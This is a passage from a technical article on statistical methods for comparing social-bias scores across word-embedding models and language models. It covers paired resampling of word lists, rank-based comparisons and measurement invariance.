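Gray and colleagues also trained nine models with each of four methods and found that SD-WEAT varied less between them than d did. Lower variation is an advantage only if the score still separates systems that really differ, since a score that equalled 1 for every model would not vary at all.

To get a margin of error, researchers need to redraw words within each list, so that career words stay on the career side. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, did something similar when they cut the lists for each social group to three or five words. Their scores kept nearly the same order as with the full lists (rank correlations of 0.85 or more). That supports ranking professions within one system. To compare two systems, researchers need to score both on the same redrawn words.

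### Two models on the same words

Suppose we run a test with four words in each set on models U and V. The numbers are invented, and we assume that cosine similarities have the same spread in both models, so that raw differences are in the same unit. The table gives the association score for names and, for attribute words, the mean similarity to the male names minus the mean similarity to the female names.

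| Words | Model U | Model V | U minus V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *John, Paul, Mike, Kevin* | 0.14, 0.08, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04 |
| *Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah* | −0.10, −0.02, −0.08, −0.04 | −0.07, −0.01, −0.06, −0.02 | −0.03, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02 |
| *executive, salary, office, business* | 0.14, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.04 |
| *home, children, wedding, relatives* | −0.04, −0.12, −0.10, −0.06 | −0.03, −0.07, −0.06, −0.04 | −0.01, −0.05, −0.04, −0.02 |

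1. Compute the raw difference in each model. It is 0.10 − (−0.06) = 0.16 in U and 0.06 − (−0.04) = 0.10 in V, so U is ahead by 0.06.
2. Draw four words from each of the four lists at random, allowing repeats, and use the same draw in both models.
3. Recompute both raw differences from the drawn words and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

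One draw might contain *John*, *John*, *Mike* and *Kevin*; *Lisa*, *Lisa*, *Amy* and *Sarah*; *office*, *office*, *executive* and *business*; and *wedding*, *wedding*, *home* and *children*. If no name has a special link to a single attribute word, the effects of the four lists add up. U's raw difference then rises from 0.16 to 0.205 and V's from 0.10 to 0.138. Both differences rise a lot, but the gap between them only grows from 0.06 to 0.068.

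Over many draws, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.08. If we instead drew different words for each model, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.14, and we could not tell which model has the larger difference. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a gap:

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}}^2 = \sigma_U^2 + \sigma_V^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_U\sigma_V$$

Here $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the two models' results over the draws, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those results, 0.95 in this example. If both models vary equally, pairing multiplies the width of the interval by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 0.71 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.32 for 0.9. Telling a d of 1.2 from 0.8 would take 55 words per set without pairing, but about 28 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5.

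Pairing therefore narrows the interval when the words' association scores are positively correlated across the two models. It doesn't help if the scores are uncorrelated, and it widens the interval if they are negatively correlated. Pairing also requires the same words on both sides, so it doesn't work for comparing two collections with word lists tailored to each.

The same steps work for d, with the standard deviation recomputed in both models for every draw. Each draw usually repeats some words, which makes the sets look more uniform and pushes d up. With eight words per set, a d of 1.2 becomes about 1.25 in a typical draw. Much of this increase cancels when the two models are similar, but less of it cancels when one model's d is near the maximum of 2. Short lists also make the interval for a raw difference too narrow, by about 13% with four words and 6% with eight.

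The interval covers only the variation in the draws. *BiAxisBias* borrows a principle from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, in which researchers declare in advance the range of items and conditions a score is meant to cover. A list of office jobs represents only office jobs, not work in general, however often researchers redraw it. To cover variation in the training text, researchers would also need to retrain the vectors.

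### Ranking across many tests

Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020), in *WEFE*, compared ranks instead of raw scores. They ran 25 tests (seven on gender, nine on ethnicity and nine on religion) on seven sets of static embeddings. For each bias measure, they averaged the absolute scores over the tests and ranked the embeddings from least to most biased. Ranking let them compare measures with different units, such as d and a score based on a sentiment classifier. Four measures ranked the embeddings similarly for gender, but much less similarly for ethnicity and religion.

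Ranks discard the size of the differences. On gender, the second and third embeddings had an average d of 0.20 and 0.41, and the last two had 0.82 and 0.84, but each pair is one rank apart. On religion, all seven averages lie between 0.11 and 0.27. Chance alone produces average absolute values of about 0.2 with 25 to 32 words per set, so ranking the embeddings on religion may mean very little.

Adding ranks together creates another problem, because the comparison between two embeddings then depends on which others are in the study. In WEFE's documentation, the overall ranking is based on the sum of a model's ranks on all the measures. In the 2020 results for all 25 tests, GloVe trained on Wikipedia and LexVec, another static embedding, tie with a sum of 24. GloVe comes out less biased if we leave out the Google News vectors, with a sum of 21 to LexVec's 22, but LexVec comes out less biased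 if we leave out the Twitter vectors instead, with 20 to GloVe's 21.

Researchers can keep the advantages of ranks and show how stable the ranks are by re-ranking the models on every resample of the words. A first-place rank is much better supported if the model comes first in 95% of the resamples than if it does so in 40%.

### Measurement invariance

All these methods deal with uncertainty about words. A comparison also requires measurement invariance, which means that the score relates to the underlying bias in the same way in each system. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the idea with a simple equation for the result of one test item:

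$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait that the test is meant to measure, $\alpha_i$ is the result when the trait is zero, $\lambda_i$ is how much the result rises with the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Under the strict definition, from the psychometrician William Meredith, two systems with the same trait value must have the same distribution of results.

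Suppose one model's score equals its bias plus 0.2, and another's equals half its bias plus 0.2. If their biases are 1.0 and 1.6, they score 1.2 and 1.0, so the less biased model looks more biased. Testing more words would narrow the uncertainty interval around the 0.2 difference but would not correct the ranking. Resampling would not reveal the error either, because each model's score relates to its bias in the same way in every resample.

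The effects of frequency and geometry on association scores are failures of this kind. If rare names move closer to unpleasant words in only one model, $\alpha$ differs between the models. If only $\alpha$ differs, researchers cannot compare the models' levels, but they can still compare how much each model changes after treatment, because $\alpha$ cancels when they subtract the score before treatment from the score after it. If $\lambda$ differs, they cannot compare the changes either.

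*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes US health programmes that used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need when choosing patients for extra care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Even perfectly accurate costs could correspond to different levels of need in the two groups. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, a measure can be reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs, without being valid.

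Bommasani and Liang tried to build comparability into the score itself. They define bias as the distance between observed associations and a stated reference, such as equal association with every group. For two groups with association strengths x and y and an equal reference, the score is

$$\frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

They apply this formula to text, static vectors and contextual models, and describe the results as comparable. But a shared formula does not by itself make scores comparable, because this score depends on the size of the cosines as well as the gap between them. Cosines of 0.12 and 0.08 give a score of 0.20. In a model where every cosine is 0.80 higher, the same gap gives 0.02. WEAT d would not change, so it is the better measure on this point.

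Their own results show the problem. On a signed version of the scale, from −0.5 for entirely male to 0.5 for entirely female, *carpenter* scores −0.02 in BERT when they average its vectors and −0.384 when they train a classifier on them. They also report that GPT-2's vectors amplify the bias in its training text, and that much of the increase disappears in the text it generates. But they measured bias in both texts by counting words, and bias in the vectors with a classifier. In all eight reported cases, the change from training text to vectors has the opposite sign to the change from vectors to generated text. The same pattern would appear if the classifier gave different readings from word counts.

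The evidence is better for systems built in the same way. Bommasani and Liang scored 104 professions in word2vec vectors trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century. The rank correlation between average gender bias and employment statistics was 0.83 using their score and 0.71 using the association measure from the 2017 WEAT paper. This is modest support, because two series that both trend over a century correlate easily, but the correlation using RIPA on the same data was only 0.26.

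Debiasing can break invariance even within one model, because it often changes the vectors along the direction that a score measures. Bommasani and Liang examined eight debiasing runs. The targeted score fell in all eight, but by their own measure, bias rose in six, stayed level in one and fell in one. Part of the disagreement arises because six of the runs targeted a faulty score, which adds the similarities to the two groups instead of subtracting one from the other.

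### Testing for invariance

Bommasani and Liang's eight criteria for a trustworthy measure do not include invariance, but later work on language models has begun to test for it. Before comparing bias scores across languages, *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures how large a difference the same procedure gives within a single language. A gap between languages is meaningful only if it exceeds that difference. The paper then checks whether a model's preferences on individual items carry over from one language to another. Researchers could apply both checks to association tests.

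Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used more than 100 language models to estimate the properties of each question in two translated benchmarks. On mathematics problems in 11 languages, question difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.50 between languages. How sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to $\lambda$, correlated at only about 0.10. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language, so noise does not explain the low figure. These are tests of ability, not bias, but they show that items can keep much of their order of difficulty while $\lambda$ changes.

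Dhar and colleagues put the languages on a common scale to find out which questions had shifted. As anchors, they used the questions whose difficulty rank varied least. Two association tests could serve the same purpose, since any competent model should associate pleasant words more with flowers than with insects, and more with instruments than with weapons. But the two tests can require different scales. In Ono and colleagues' whitened vectors, all seven models had similar scores on flowers and insects, but one scored near zero on instruments and weapons. Rescaling the models to match their scores on the second test would make their scores on the first test differ.

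*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that some survey researchers consider strict invariance too restrictive a requirement for comparisons, and that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries. Sühr and colleagues hold that invariance between language models "cannot be taken for granted", but they still see value in leaderboards as rankings on a particular dataset. Approximate invariance may be enough to rank systems by bias if researchers can put a limit on how far the systems depart from strict invariance. If $\alpha$ is zero in every system and $\lambda$ differs by at most 20%, only systems whose biases are within 20% of each other can be ranked in the wrong order. No study has yet put such a limit on WEAT d.
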